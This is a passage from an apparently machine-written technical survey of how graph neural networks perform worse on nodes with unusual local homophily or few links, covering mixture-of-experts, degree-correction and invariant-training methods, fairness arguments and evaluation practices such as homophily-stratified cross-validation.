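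On the heterophilic graphs, the comparison depends on the baseline. On Roman-empire, all three designs have larger gaps than the GCN, but their gaps are 0.064 to 0.126 smaller than GraphSAGE's. On Amazon-ratings, every model does better on rare products than on the whole test set. The large positive numbers for H2GCN and ACM-GCN mean that they have a smaller advantage on rare products than the GCN does, not that these products are hard for them.

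This pattern does not fit Loveland and colleagues' second theorem, which predicts more benefit on heterophilic graphs than on homophilic ones. But real features are noisy, and a node's own features can correct some of the errors its neighbours cause. The baseline also matters, because a specialised design could improve less on the residual GCN that Ness and colleagues used than on the simpler GCN in the earlier work.

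### Sending nodes to different filters

A mixture of experts contains several models, called experts, and a gate that sets how much weight each one gets. *Node-wise Filtering in Graph Neural Networks* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to graphs with a model called Node-MoE, whose experts use different filters. A low-pass filter keeps what a node has in common with its neighbours, and a high-pass filter keeps the differences.

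Han and colleagues motivate the design with a two-pattern random graph like the one that Mao and colleagues used. They prove that a classifier fitted to homophilic nodes after plain averaging can have a large loss on heterophilic nodes. In a large graph, that loss is roughly at least

R × (q − p) × ‖μ − ν‖ / (2(p + q))

where p and q are the heterophilic nodes' probabilities of linking to the same class and to the other class, μ and ν are the average features of the two classes, and R is the size of the classifier's weights. If the model instead reverses the sign of the heterophilic nodes' averages, one boundary can almost certainly separate the classes for all nodes. But the proof applies this reversal to exactly the heterophilic nodes, so it assumes that the model already knows which nodes those are.

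In practice, local homophily depends on labels that the model does not have. The gate instead compares a node's features with those around it. Its input is

[X, |AX − X|, |A²X − X|]

where X is the node's own features, and AX and A²X are the results of one and two rounds of aggregation. With plain averages, |AX − X| is (2, 2) for D, (1.3, 1.3) for E and (1, 1) for A. Their local homophily is 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so in this example the difference in features ranks the papers correctly. The gate turns its input into a weight for each expert, and the model adds up the experts' representations using those weights.

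Noisy features make this much harder. In the earlier two-class example, once the neighbours' average is known, finding a node's pattern is the same problem as finding its class. A gate could assign a node to the minority whenever its own feature and its neighbours' average have opposite signs. This rule would be right for about 84% of the nodes in each group, but majority nodes are nine times as common, so only just over a third of the nodes assigned to the minority would belong there.

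A node's position in the graph can provide extra evidence about which expert suits it. Han and colleagues divided graphs into communities and found that homophily varied between them, from below 0.5 to near 1 in Cora and from near 0 to above 0.6 in Chameleon. Their gate is itself a GNN, so it is likely to assign nearby nodes to similar experts. A simpler gate that used only each node's own features did no better than a single expert.

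The table compares Node-MoE with ChebNetII, the model that it uses as its experts. ChebNetII learns one filter for the whole graph.

| Graph | ChebNetII | Node-MoE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88.7% | 89.4% | 0.7 |
| CiteSeer | 76.9% | 77.8% | 0.9 |
| PubMed | 88.9% | 89.6% | 0.7 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 72.3% | 73.2% | 0.9 |
| Chameleon | 71.1% | 73.6% | 2.5 |
| Squirrel | 57.1% | 62.3% | 5.2 |
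| Actor | 35.7% | 36.3% | 0.6 |

The two largest gains are on the graphs with duplicate pages. LINKX, which uses each page's exact list of neighbours, has the second-highest Squirrel score in the same comparison, at 61.8%. Some of the differences between models on Squirrel may therefore reflect how well they exploit the duplicates.

The gate seems to learn something about homophily. On Chameleon, it gives the high-pass expert more weight at nodes with lower homophily, and on CiteSeer, it gives the low-pass expert more weight at nodes with higher homophily.

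Han and colleagues report accuracy by local homophily only for Chameleon, so it is the one graph with a direct test of whether Node-MoE helps every kind of node. Node-MoE was more accurate there than the single ChebNetII, except on nodes with very high homophily, which are the rarest in that graph.

Later work also combines experts with filters. In *MORGAN*, Liu and Yan criticise earlier mixtures that assign experts to different distances without a firm theoretical basis.

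### Choosing between a feature-only model and a GNN

Mowst, a model by Zeng and colleagues, uses only two experts, an MLP and a GNN. It runs the MLP first and calculates a confidence C between 0 and 1 based on how far the MLP's class probabilities are from equal. It then uses the MLP's prediction with probability C and the GNN's otherwise. A variant, Mowst*, averages the two predictions, weighting the MLP's by C and the GNN's by 1 − C.

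During training, Mowst minimises the average over the labelled nodes of

C × (MLP's loss) + (1 − C) × (GNN's loss)

Suppose the MLP gives D a 90% chance of being about cardiology, while the GNN gives it 40% because of D's mixed neighbours. For two classes, Mowst can set C to four times the variance of the MLP's probabilities, which is 0.64 here. The expected loss is then 0.40, compared with 0.92 from the GNN alone. If the MLP gave each class 50%, C would be zero and Mowst would always use the GNN.

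Zeng and colleagues train the two experts in turn, keeping one fixed while they update the other. They show that where the GNN's loss is lower than any MLP could achieve, the MLP's optimal output is the same probability for every class. Its confidence is then zero, and the model uses the GNN's prediction, so nodes don't need to be labeled as homophilic or heterophilic.

However, the MLP doesn't use a node's neighbours, so it gives two nodes with the same features the same confidence, even if only one has typical neighbours. Mowst can still help rare nodes when their own features are clear. In the two-class example, suppose Mowst uses the MLP only when the MLP's confidence exceeds 89.7%, the accuracy of classifying by the neighbours' average. Accuracy on the minority then rises from 0.4% to 47%, while accuracy on the majority falls from 99.6% to 98%. This matches the earlier classifier that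 used both the node's own feature and the neighbours' average to maximise overall accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues report that the better of the two Mowst variants beat a plain GCN by 0.8 to 1.3 points on six real graphs. Adding an MLP expert to H2GCN raised accuracy by 0.3 to 2.1 points on three heterophilic graphs. These are averages over the whole test set, so they do not show whether rare nodes benefited.

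Average accuracy is especially hard to interpret here because of an effect Zeng and colleagues call denoising. Sometimes the MLP takes over a small set of unusual training nodes and memorises them, which effectively removes them from the GNN's training data and lets the GNN fit the remaining nodes better. Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement in these cases to the GNN's cleaner training data, not to the MLP's performance on the unusual nodes. If those nodes belong to a rare pattern, average accuracy could rise while the GNN learns even less about that pattern.

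### Corrections for nodes with few neighbours

Other methods adapt a GNN to a node's degree, which is easier to use than homophily because it requires no labels. Tang and colleagues proposed a GCN that generates different weights for different degrees. It also assigns provisional labels to unlabelled nodes, which makes a low-degree node more likely to have a labelled neighbour. They reported large gains on low-degree nodes.

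Tail-GNN, another method for low-degree nodes, tries to supply the information that missing neighbours would have provided. During training, it removes links from well-connected nodes to create artificial low-degree ones. The model can then learn how a small neighbourhood differs from a full one, and use that difference to correct for missing neighbours in nodes that really have few.

RawlsGCN corrects training instead. In a GCN, a node's influence on the weight updates depends on the sum of its averaging weights, which tends to grow with degree. For example, if all of a node's neighbours have degree 3, the sum under Kipf and Welling's formula is 0.85 for a node with one neighbour and 1.94 for a node with 15. RawlsGCN rescales the table of links until every row and column adds up to 1, so that each node has equal influence. One version uses the rescaled table throughout the model, and another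 uses it only to correct the weight updates. The evaluation measures overall accuracy and how much the average loss varies between degree groups.

Giving nodes equal influence on training addresses slow learning but not a lack of information. In the earlier degree example, no correction to the training updates could raise accuracy for nodes with one neighbour above 70.5% without other information. These methods also target a different group from the homophily tail, since low-degree nodes are common in most graphs and may have typical neighbours.

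### Rewiring and invariant training

Rewiring changes the graph rather than the model, by adding or removing links. In Ness and colleagues' swapping experiment, extra same-class neighbours raised tail scores on PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, which shows that rewiring can help rare nodes. But the experiment used the true classes to choose the links, so it doesn't show how well a practical method would work. Such a method has to estimate which nodes share a class, and its estimates may be least reliable for nodes whose neighbours are misleading.

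Invariant training is designed to learn a relationship between features and classes that holds in several environments. This works well when the environment is irrelevant to the class. Mao and colleagues argue that homophily does not meet this condition, because the relationship between neighbours and class changes from one pattern to the other. In the two-class example, only the node's own feature relates to class in the same way in both groups, so a model that relied on it alone would lose the very high accuracy that neighbours provide for the majority.

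Mao and colleagues trained EERM, an invariant learning method, on majority nodes and tested it on minority nodes. This test measures accuracy on the minority directly, unlike an ordinary benchmark.

| Model | PubMed | ogbn-arxiv | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 51.0% | 34.9% | 32.1% | 43.4% |
| GCN with EERM | 65.4% | 34.2% | 40.9% | 45.8% |
| GCNII | 67.8% | 36.8% | 37.2% | 41.3% |
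| GCNII with EERM | 67.6% | 40.3% | 44.3% | 48.6% |
| MLP | 68.4% | 33.2% | 24.6% | 34.8% |

EERM raised the GCN's accuracy on three of the four graphs. It also helped GCNII on three, and GCNII with EERM was the best model in the table on every graph except PubMed, where the MLP did slightly better. Invariant training can help with an unfamiliar pattern, but the benefit depends on the underlying GNN. The test is harsher than ordinary training because the training set contains no minority nodes.

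Mao and colleagues found less benefit in published results on Facebook-100, a collection of social networks. Average homophily differs by 0.36 between its training and test sets, but existing methods for handling such shifts improved average performance by only 0.12%. According to Ness and colleagues, *Leveraging Invariant Principle for Heterophilic Graph Structure Distribution Shifts* compares high- and low-homophily test nodes in groups of equal size. This can show whether one pattern is harder, but not whether its rarity is the reason.

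### Pretraining without labels

Training a model without labels might keep it from learning the majority's rule too strongly. One common method is a masked autoencoder, which hides some nodes' features and learns to reconstruct them from the surrounding graph. But this still encourages connected nodes to look alike. *Discrepancy-Aware Graph Mask Auto-Encoder* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that on the Squirrel dataset, two existing methods gave connected nodes of different classes representations that were much more similar than their original features.

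Their own model, DGMAE, has a second task. As well as reconstructing hidden features, it learns to reconstruct the difference between a node and its neighbours. For D, whose neighbours average (3, 3), that difference is (2, −2). The model does not use every link equally for this task. It is more likely to select links to neighbours that receive little weight when it reconstructs features, since those neighbours are probably less similar to the node. A setting λ controls the balance between the two tasks:

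total loss = (1 − λ) × (feature loss) + λ × (difference loss)

Zheng and colleagues tested DGMAE on 17 homophilic and heterophilic datasets and report that it outperformed earlier self-supervised methods at node classification, node clustering and graph classification. These gains are measured over whole benchmarks, so they do not establish that performance on rare nodes improved.

After pretraining, the final classifier also still has to be trained on labelled nodes. If most of those nodes are typical papers, the classifier may give too little weight to the difference between D and its neighbours, even if the representation preserves it. Ness and colleagues propose testing models pretrained on many graphs as they tested their own GNNs, by measuring the tail gap and then retraining the classifier while keeping the representation fixed.

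## When a structural gap is unfair

Narrowing the gap between common and rare nodes often lowers accuracy elsewhere. Whether that cost is worth paying depends partly on whether the gap is unfair. There are three main positions:

- Unequal accuracy between structural groups is unfair in itself.
- Unequal accuracy is unfair when structure tracks a protected attribute, such as gender.
- Unequal accuracy is a technical fault with no moral weight of its own.

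If unequal accuracy is unfair in itself, researchers can measure it on almost any graph by comparing accuracy across nodes with different degrees or local homophily. If it is unfair only when linked to a protected attribute, they need a graph of people that records the attribute, and few benchmarks do.

### Four models and four standards

Suppose a job site uses a GNN to predict which users suit a vacancy. The site has 100 well-connected users, of whom 60 are suitable, and 100 users with few connections, of whom 40 are suitable. The table compares four possible models.

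| Model | Accuracy, well connected | Accuracy, few connections | Selected, well connected | Selected, few connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 70% | 60% | 38% |
| 2 | 86% | 80% | 58% | 40% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 55% | 45% |
| 4 | 90% | 70% | 50% | 50% |

Each model is the best by a different standard:

- Model 1 has the highest average accuracy, at 84%.
- Model 2 best meets the Rawlsian aim, named after the philosopher John Rawls, of making the worst-off group as well off as possible. Its lower accuracy is 80%.
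- Model 3 achieves accuracy parity, which means equal accuracy in both groups.
- Model 4 achieves statistical parity, which means that both groups receive the favourable prediction at the same rate.

*Fairness in Graph Mining*, by Dong, Ma and colleagues, describes a further standard called equality of opportunity, which requires a model to select the same share of the suitable people in each group. Model 3 meets this standard too, since it selects 75% of the suitable users in both groups.

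All of these standards have drawbacks. Model 3 treats the groups equally but is less accurate than Model 2 for both. A perfect model would fail statistical parity because it would select 60% of one group and 40% of the other. The Rawlsian aim can make the overall result worse. Dong and colleagues give an example from influence maximisation, which means choosing whom to inform first so that news spreads as widely as possible. If one group has few links to everyone else, reaching more of that group can use up many of the first contacts, and far fewer people may hear the news overall.

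RawlsGCN, which gives nodes equal influence on training, is named after Rawls, but it measures fairness by how much the average loss varies with degree. A model can therefore do well on that measure by performing equally badly on nodes of every degree.

### The case that unequal accuracy is unfair in itself

Two equally suitable users should have the same chance of a correct prediction, because the number of connections they have on the site is no evidence of how well they would do the job. The same applies to two equally clear papers, one much cited and the other not. Dong and colleagues call this standard degree-related fairness. It requires a model to be about equally useful to all nodes, whatever their degree (number of connections).

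*CAFIN* (Arun, Aanegola and colleagues, 2023) takes the same position. It divides nodes at the median degree into popular and unpopular halves, and treats a difference in accuracy between the halves as unfair. One reason it gives is that much graph data has no record of sensitive attributes, while every graph has degrees. That makes degree convenient to study, but it does not show that people with few links have a moral claim to equal accuracy.

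CAFIN adds a penalty to GraphSAGE's training that weighs more heavily on nodes with few links. Its measure of unfairness, "imparity", is the difference in accuracy between the better-linked and less-linked halves of the nodes, calculated for each class and then averaged with weights for class size. In node classification, CAFIN reduced imparity by 18% to 80% on six datasets. Overall accuracy changed by between a gain of 0.2 points and a loss of 7.7 points.

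The difference in accuracy between popular and unpopular nodes can shrink without the unpopular nodes benefiting. On a network of computer products sold by Amazon, imparity fell by 80% and overall accuracy by 7.5 points. If imparity is the plain difference in accuracy between two halves of equal size, and their accuracies were 90% and 80% before the change, both would fall, to about 78.5% and 76.5%. The unpopular half would have gained only if the original difference was more than about 19 points.

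*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also treats degree as a matter of fairness. It compares 12 methods by the difference in accuracy between the 20% of test nodes with the highest degree and the 20% with the lowest. On the four graphs for which it shows all 12, most methods did better on high-degree nodes, but the size of the difference varied by method and graph. For a pretrained model called GFT, it was 14.6 points on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, and 3.6 points on ElePhoto, a product network. A different method had the smallest difference on each of the four graphs, so the paper's results don't support recommending any single model as the fairest.

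The nodes in those four graphs are papers, articles and products. Misclassifying a product might be unfair to its seller, though not to the product itself. Whether the seller loses anything depends on how someone uses the prediction.

### The case that the gap is only a technical fault

Most research on local homophily treats the gap as a problem of accuracy. This does not imply that the gap has no moral weight, though there is a good case that it has none. In the Roman-empire dataset, for example, the nodes are words, and mislabeling a word's grammatical role does not wrong anyone.

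A gap can also come from a lack of information. In the earlier degree example, a model using only the neighbours' average did much worse on nodes with one neighbour than on nodes with 20, even though it applied the best possible rule to both. Without more information, it could close the gap only by making worse predictions for the nodes with 20 neighbours.

A performance gap may be unacceptable even when its cause is understood. If a lender's model makes more mistakes about applicants with few links, those mistakes harm the applicants whatever the cause. The lender may also have other options, such as asking for more information or having staff review unclear cases.

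More accurate predictions can harm the people they are about. Subramonian and colleagues give the example of GNNs used for surveillance, where reducing degree bias could further violate the privacy of people with few links. They argue that researchers should reduce a performance gap only when the task serves the interests of marginalised people. On this view, the moral importance of a gap depends on how the predictions affect people, so a gap that is unjust in one system could protect people in another.

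### When structure tracks a protected attribute

It is easier to argue that a gap is unfair when it falls mostly on a protected group. Suppose a GNN is 90% accurate for people with typical neighbourhoods and 60% accurate for people with unusual ones. If 10% of men and 30% of women have unusual neighbourhoods, accuracy is 87% for men and 81% for women, even though the model never uses gender.

Links can also reveal a protected attribute. If people mostly link to others of the same gender, averaging over neighbours brings gender into each person's representation. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes how repeated aggregation can amplify such correlations, even if developers remove the sensitive attribute from the features.

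*On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (Loveland, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) connects statistical parity and equality of opportunity with homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to have similar attributes. Loveland and Koutra later studied what happens when people's local homophily differs from that of the training data.

### Loveland and Koutra's theorem

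In *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, Loveland and Koutra (2024) analyse a GNN whose training data links class to a sensitive attribute. Suppose the classes are builders and nurses, and every builder in the training data is a man and every nurse a woman. Each person has two features, one that tends to reflect their job and one that tends to reflect their gender. The model cannot learn from this data which feature matters, so it uses both.

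Now take two builders from outside the training data, a man u and a woman v. Both have d neighbours and a local homophily of h + α, where h is the training homophily. For the simplified GCN, (A + I)XW, Theorem 3.1 gives the difference between their scores for the correct class:

score(u) − score(v) = [μ(s)²k / (n(μ(l)² + μ(s)²))] × [1 + d(2h + 2α − 1)] / [1 + d(2h − 1)]

Here n is the number of training nodes, k is the number of builders among them, and μ(l) and μ(s) are the average strengths of the job and gender features. Working through the proof gives twice this value, but the factor of two does not affect how the difference changes with α.

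Loveland and Koutra conclude that the difference grows as local homophily moves away from the training level. Their formula does not support this in general. The part that depends on α simplifies to

1 + 2dα / (1 + d(2h − 1))

When α is zero, this equals 1, so the model gives the woman a lower score even without a shift in homophily. That difference comes from the link between job and gender in the training data. A shift can enlarge, shrink or reverse the difference. The table shows the difference for people with ten neighbours, as a multiple of its value when α is zero.

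| Local homophily of u and v | Training homophily 0.8 | Training homophily 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.29 | 1.80 |
| 0.2 | −0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | −0.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | −1.40 |
| 1 | 1.57 | −2.20 |

In the homophilic case, lowering local homophily from 0.8 to 0.5 almost removes the difference. At 0.2 the difference is reversed and the woman gets the higher score, but the difference is still smaller than for typical people. It becomes larger only when local homophily falls below 0.1.

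A difference in scores also doesn't always change the predictions. Suppose the job feature is stronger than the gender feature and neither is noisy. The model then assigns u and v to the same class at every level of homophily, except where their scores are tied. At a local homophily of 0.2 in the homophilic case, it misclassifies both as nurses. If the gender feature is stronger, the model assigns them to different classes, even when α is zero. Noise could make the size of the scores matter for statistical parity, but the theorem gives no estimate of that effect.

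The result also depends on who the neighbours are. The proof assumes that a person's neighbours in the same class share their sensitive attribute, and that the other neighbours differ in both class and attribute. The female builder's neighbours are therefore female builders and male nurses, although the training data contains neither. If she had the same neighbours as the male builder, the difference between their scores would not depend on α.

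### Three datasets about people

Loveland and Koutra found few suitable datasets for testing the idea. Several fairness benchmarks link people with similar features, which makes the graphs highly homophilic, and the creators of others did not fully document how they chose the nodes. Loveland and Koutra therefore built three datasets of their own from existing networks.

| Dataset | People | Links | Prediction | Sensitive attribute | Edge homophily |
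|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolokers-Fair | 11,758 | 519,000 | Whether a crowdsourcing worker should be banned | English or other main language | 0.58 |
| FB-Penn94-Fair | 7,016 | 59,845 | A student's main subject | Gender | 0.39 |
| Pokec-Fair | 69,949 | 130,000 | A user's field of work | Gender | 0.38 |

They call the last two heterophilic, but both have five classes, as Amazon-ratings does, so a homophily of nearly 0.4 may still be well above chance.

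For each dataset they compared an ordinary random split with one that favoured people with common levels of local homophily for training and people with rare levels for testing. They trained a GCN, GraphSAGE, LINKX, and GCN and GraphSAGE versions of two GNN methods designed for fairness, FairGNN and Nifty. They ran each experiment three times.

They also wanted to vary a graph's homophily without changing its people, so they wrote a generator that rewires links. Given a target distribution of local homophily, it works out whose homophily must rise or fall, then replaces links in ways that bring the people at both ends closer to their targets. Someone with ten neighbours, four of them in the same class, needs three replacements to reach a homophily of 0.7. Adding links alone would take ten new ones, so rewiring changes degrees much less. Where replacement is not enough, the generator also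 adds some links.

The rewired graphs came close to most of their targets. On Tolokers-Fair, the distance from a strongly heterophilic target fell from 0.41 to 0.06. But the generator rewires links based only on class, so it may also change how strongly links correlate with gender or language.

### What the 24% and 30% measure

Loveland and Koutra report that unfairness rises by up to 24 percentage points on real data and 30 on the rewired graphs. They measure unfairness as statistical parity difference, the difference between two groups in how often they receive a given prediction, and take the largest difference across the five classes. They then subtract the MLP's value from the GNN's and compare the result under the two splits.

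The 24-point rise comes from the GraphSAGE version of FairGNN on Pokec-Fair. Its parity difference was 70 points below the MLP's with the random split and 46 points below with the shifted one, so by this measure it was still much fairer than the MLP after the shift. Plain GraphSAGE had a similar rise of 23 points, but it went from 15 points below the MLP to 8 above, which is stronger evidence that using the links can make a model less fair.

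The subtraction makes the rise harder to interpret, because either a less fair GNN or a fairer MLP could cause it. It also hides how unequal the MLP was. On the random split of Pokec-Fair, one version of Nifty had a parity difference 76 points lower than the MLP's. A parity difference cannot be negative, so the MLP, which never used the links, must have had one of at least 76 points.

Average changes were smaller than the maximum and differed between datasets:

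| Dataset | Distance between training and test homophily | Average change in parity difference |
|---|---|---|
| FB-Penn94-Fair | 0.037 | −3.4 points |
| Tolokers-Fair | 0.082 | +8.6 points |
| Pokec-Fair | 0.179 | +13.6 points |

Loveland and Koutra describe the relationship between distance and unfairness as nearly linear, but three datasets are too few to establish this, especially when they also differ in their classes, sensitive attributes and sizes.

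The rewired graphs are a better test of homophily because they change the connections but keep the same people. When the graph was mostly homophilic and the test set favoured heterophilic nodes, the parity difference rose by 8.8 points on average. In mostly heterophilic graphs, it fell by 5.4 points. The 30-point maximum comes from a version of Nifty on a homophilic rewiring of Pokec-Fair.

This asymmetry differs from the theorem's prediction. In the table of score differences, the difference shrinks when moving from 0.8 to 0.2 in a homophilic graph and grows when moving from 0.2 to 0.8 in a heterophilic graph. The main result on real data also fits poorly with the paper's summary, which attributes the largest rises to heterophilic nodes in homophilic graphs. The 24-point rise occurred on Pokec-Fair, which the paper classes as heterophilic.

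A low parity difference also does not mean that a model works well. On Tolokers-Fair, both versions of Nifty had parity differences 20 points below the MLP's on the random split, but their F1 scores were more than 60 points lower. A model that gave everyone the same prediction would have perfect statistical parity but be useless. These experiments show that unusual neighbourhoods can change how often groups receive a given prediction, but the results do not include accuracy for each group, so they do not show whether one gender or language group gets more wrong predictions.

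### Which interventions address the cause

Fair GNNs do not reliably solve the problem. FairGNN and Nifty had lower parity differences than the standard models on the random splits of Tolokers-Fair and Pokec-Fair, but often lost some of that advantage after the shift. LINKX changed least on the real data, but its parity difference rose by 22 points on homophilic rewirings of Pokec-Fair and FB-Penn94-Fair.

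Studies of link prediction, the task of predicting which nodes should connect, point to similar difficulties. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026) compared fairness methods on 256 synthetic graphs for each of several uses. Fairness varied much more than performance, so a small change in the links could make the results much less fair while barely changing accuracy. The methods' results depended mostly on whether they addressed the source of bias in the graph, rather than on how strongly they intervened.

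The relevant structure may also lie beyond a person's direct neighbours. *k-hop Fairness* (2026) measures fairness in link prediction separately at each distance, because combining several distances into one score can hide where the bias occurs. Fairness methods may also fail to transfer between types of model. *Graph Learning* (2025) notes that techniques built around message passing do not apply to graph transformers, which lack it.

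### Whether degree can stand in for disadvantage

Loveland and Koutra object to fairness studies that use structural traits as sensitive attributes. They argue that a sensitive attribute is a characteristic for which people have been treated differently, such as gender. Some studies have instead used network traits in the Wikipedia graphs Squirrel and Chameleon. Loveland and Koutra call such choices arbitrary and argue that this approach confuses unfairness to people with the ordinary relationship between structure and performance.

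The objection is convincing for Wikipedia pages. It is less convincing where degree reflects someone's standing. Subramonian and colleagues list several groups who could lose out from degree bias:

- authors of little-cited papers, when a model predicts the papers' topics
- junior researchers, when a model predicts who would be a suitable collaborator
- creators of new or niche products, when a model assigns products to categories
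- authors of short or standalone websites, when a model predicts the sites' topics

In these cases, having few links may be part of the disadvantage. If a system recommends junior researchers less accurately because they have few collaborators, they may find fewer new collaborators and stay at a low degree. New users of a social network could face the same problem. This feedback would make a structural gap unfair even if the gap affected men and women equally.

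Degree is a crude measure of disadvantage because it doesn't show why a node has few links. A new user and a famous person who rarely uses a site may both have few. Dong and colleagues report that inactive users of recommender systems tend to get worse recommendations because they reveal less about their preferences. Some of them may have chosen to reveal little, and a fair system should perhaps respect that choice.

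Local homophily is even harder to treat as a social group. Like the papers in the two arXiv graphs, the same person can be homophilic for one prediction task and heterophilic for another, and they would not normally know which group they were in. But Loveland and Koutra point out that harmful processes such as forced segregation can shape local patterns in social networks. Where that has happened, an unusual neighbourhood may reflect past discrimination.

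### Evidence of harm outside benchmarks

The evidence on degree bias comes almost entirely from benchmarks, and researchers infer the social consequences. Subramonian and colleagues reason from their benchmark results that if social scientists classified papers with a degree-biased GNN, the errors could lead to incorrect findings and deny authors recognition. They did not study authors who had been denied recognition this way. *Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning* illustrates the problem with a painter and a conductor who have fewer links than a music producer, but the accompanying measurements come from Cora, a citation network.

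Arun and colleagues cite a deployed system, the job platform XING, as an example of gender discrimination. This is evidence of unfairness towards a protected group, but it does not show that a GNN was responsible or that people with few links did worse. Loveland and Koutra's datasets describe real people, but the predictions about their bans and occupations were experiments and were not used to make decisions about them.

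Showing harm would require tracking what happens after a prediction. A job site could compare how often suitable people with few connections get interviews before and after it changes its model, and break the results down by gender. Subramonian and colleagues recommend monitoring deployed GNNs and examining why some people have so few links.

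## What the gap means for measuring and trusting a model

Most studies report a single accuracy figure for the whole test set. If a model does worse on unusual nodes, that figure depends on how many of them the test set contains. If a share s of the nodes is unusual,

average accuracy = (1 − s) × (accuracy on typical nodes) + s × (accuracy on unusual nodes)

Suppose two models have these accuracies:

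| Model | Typical nodes | Unusual nodes | Average, 10% unusual | Average, 40% unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 45% | 87.3% | 73.2% |
| B | 86% | 70% | 84.4% | 79.6% |

Neither model changes between the last two columns, but A's average falls by 14 points and B overtakes it. Their averages are equal when about 19% of the nodes are unusual. Someone who chooses A because it scored higher on a benchmark with few unusual nodes could be choosing the worse model if their own network has many.

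### Test sets with the same mix of patterns

The mix also varies by chance between random test sets from the same graph. Jami, Altstidl and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal*, measured how much this matters and proposed HpStrat, a way of splitting nodes that keeps the mix constant. They use it for cross-validation, which divides the nodes into equal parts called folds and tests the model on each fold in turn. With four folds, one is for testing, one for validation and two for training.

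HpStrat has three steps:

1. Calculate every node's local homophily and sort the nodes into ten ranges of equal width.
2. Within each range, separate the nodes by class and shuffle them.
3. Deal out each of these groups to the folds one node at a time, starting with the fold that has the fewest nodes so far.

If a group has ten nodes, two of the four folds get three each and the other two get two. On Cora, the average homophily of a random fold differed from the whole graph's by about 1.1 percentage points. Balancing only the classes reduced the difference to 0.8 points, and HpStrat reduced it to 0.05.

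To test whether such differences affect scores, Jami and colleagues created 200 random folds for each of nine combinations of model and dataset. In all nine, accuracy tended to be higher on folds with higher homophily. The share of the variation in accuracy that homophily explained (R²) ranged from 0.021 for GPR-GNN on Actor to 0.289 for APPNP on Cora. On Cora, each extra point of homophily was associated with about 0.7 more points of accuracy.

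The mix of homophilic and heterophilic nodes in a fold affects accuracy, but most of the variation in accuracy had other causes, even on Cora. Folds with more homophilic nodes tended to have higher accuracy, though mislabelled nodes could again explain some of this relationship. It was weakest, but still positive, on the three heterophilic graphs, Chameleon, Amazon-ratings and Actor. If rarity alone made nodes hard to classify, folds on these graphs with more homophilic nodes, which are rare there, should have had lower accuracy.

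Jami and colleagues then compared ways of splitting the nodes into folds, using seven GNNs on 15 datasets. The table shows how much each method reduced the standard deviation of accuracy between folds relative to random folds, averaged over all models and datasets.

| Experiment | Balancing classes only | HpStrat |
|---|---|---|
| Four folds, one seed | 0.12 points | 0.53 points |
| Five folds, one seed | −0.11 points | 0.36 points |
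| Four folds, six seeds | 0.20 points | 0.26 points |

HpStrat gave the steadiest results on 13 of the 15 datasets in the first experiment, all except Wisconsin and Actor, where most nodes fall in the lowest homophily ranges. But in the version with six seeds, which is the most reliable, HpStrat was only 0.06 points better than balancing the classes. The small Wisconsin graph alone accounts for 0.16 of the 0.26 points.

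The splitting method also changed which model came first on 8 of the 15 datasets. Some of these changes mean little. On Photo, a network of Amazon products, GPR-GNN led MixHop by 0.01 points with class-balanced folds.

A steadier average can still hide a group that the model often misclassifies. If 10% of the nodes in every fold are unusual, model A scores 87.3% on each fold while misclassifying more than half of the unusual nodes. Researchers cannot tell from these identical scores that its accuracy would fall to 73.2% on a network with more unusual nodes. To see this, they have to report the accuracy and node count for each group.

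HpStrat makes this easier by giving every fold its share of rare nodes, but it cannot increase their number. For example, Roman-empire has 81 words in its highest homophily range, so each of four folds would get only about 20. With 20 words, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 11 points.

### Training on the majority and testing on the minority

Mao and colleagues tested a much larger change in the mix. They use the term "structural shift" for when neighbourhoods relate to classes differently in the training and test nodes. In their example, a recommender system gives established users recommendations that closely match their known tastes, while new users get more varied ones. A model trained on the established users' links could misread those of the new users.

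Their experiment, which trains models only on majority nodes and tests them only on minority nodes, is an extreme case of structural shift. To show the size of the effect, they also trained a GCN on a random split of the same size.

| Model | Training nodes | PubMed | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Random | 89.2% | 73.0% |
| GCN | Majority only | 51.0% | 34.9% |
| MLP | Majority only | 68.4% | 33.2% |
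| GCN with SRGNN | Majority only | 57.9% | 40.4% |

The GCN's accuracy fell by 38 points on both graphs. SRGNN, a method for handling differences between training and test data, helped on both graphs but left the GCN less accurate than a plain MLP on PubMed. On ogbn-arxiv, SRGNN gave the best result, narrowly ahead of GCNII with EERM, but that result was still 33 points below the GCN's score on the random split.

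The 38-point fall probably overstates the gap under ordinary training. The random split has a mixed test set, so the two GCN rows differ in both their training and test nodes. Some of the fall occurs because minority nodes are harder for a GCN, even one trained on a normal mix. The rest comes from removing every minority node from the training and validation sets, which ordinary training does not do.

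Measuring the randomly trained GCN's accuracy on the minority nodes alone would separate these two effects. The closest figures come from Ness and colleagues, whose GCN had macro-F1 tail gaps of more than 0.3 on both graphs after ordinary training. These figures are not directly comparable, because the metric differs and the tail leaves out the less extreme minority nodes, but they suggest that a large gap remains without the artificial split.

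The majority-to-minority split is therefore most useful as a stress test for models that may be applied to patterns missing from their labelled data. Structural shift can also occur when several organisations train a shared model without pooling their graphs. *FedSST* warns that structural differences can let a few participants dominate the shared model.

### Estimating homophily without labels

Local homophily depends on nodes' true classes, which are not yet known when a model is in use. A developer who wants to flag possibly unreliable predictions therefore cannot identify exactly which nodes have neighbours mostly from other classes.

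One substitute is to use the model's predicted classes. *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (2022) defines a measure of this kind:

log((a + 1) / (b + 1))

Here a is the number of neighbours with the same predicted class as the node, and b is the number with a different one. The measure is positive when most neighbours share the node's predicted class.

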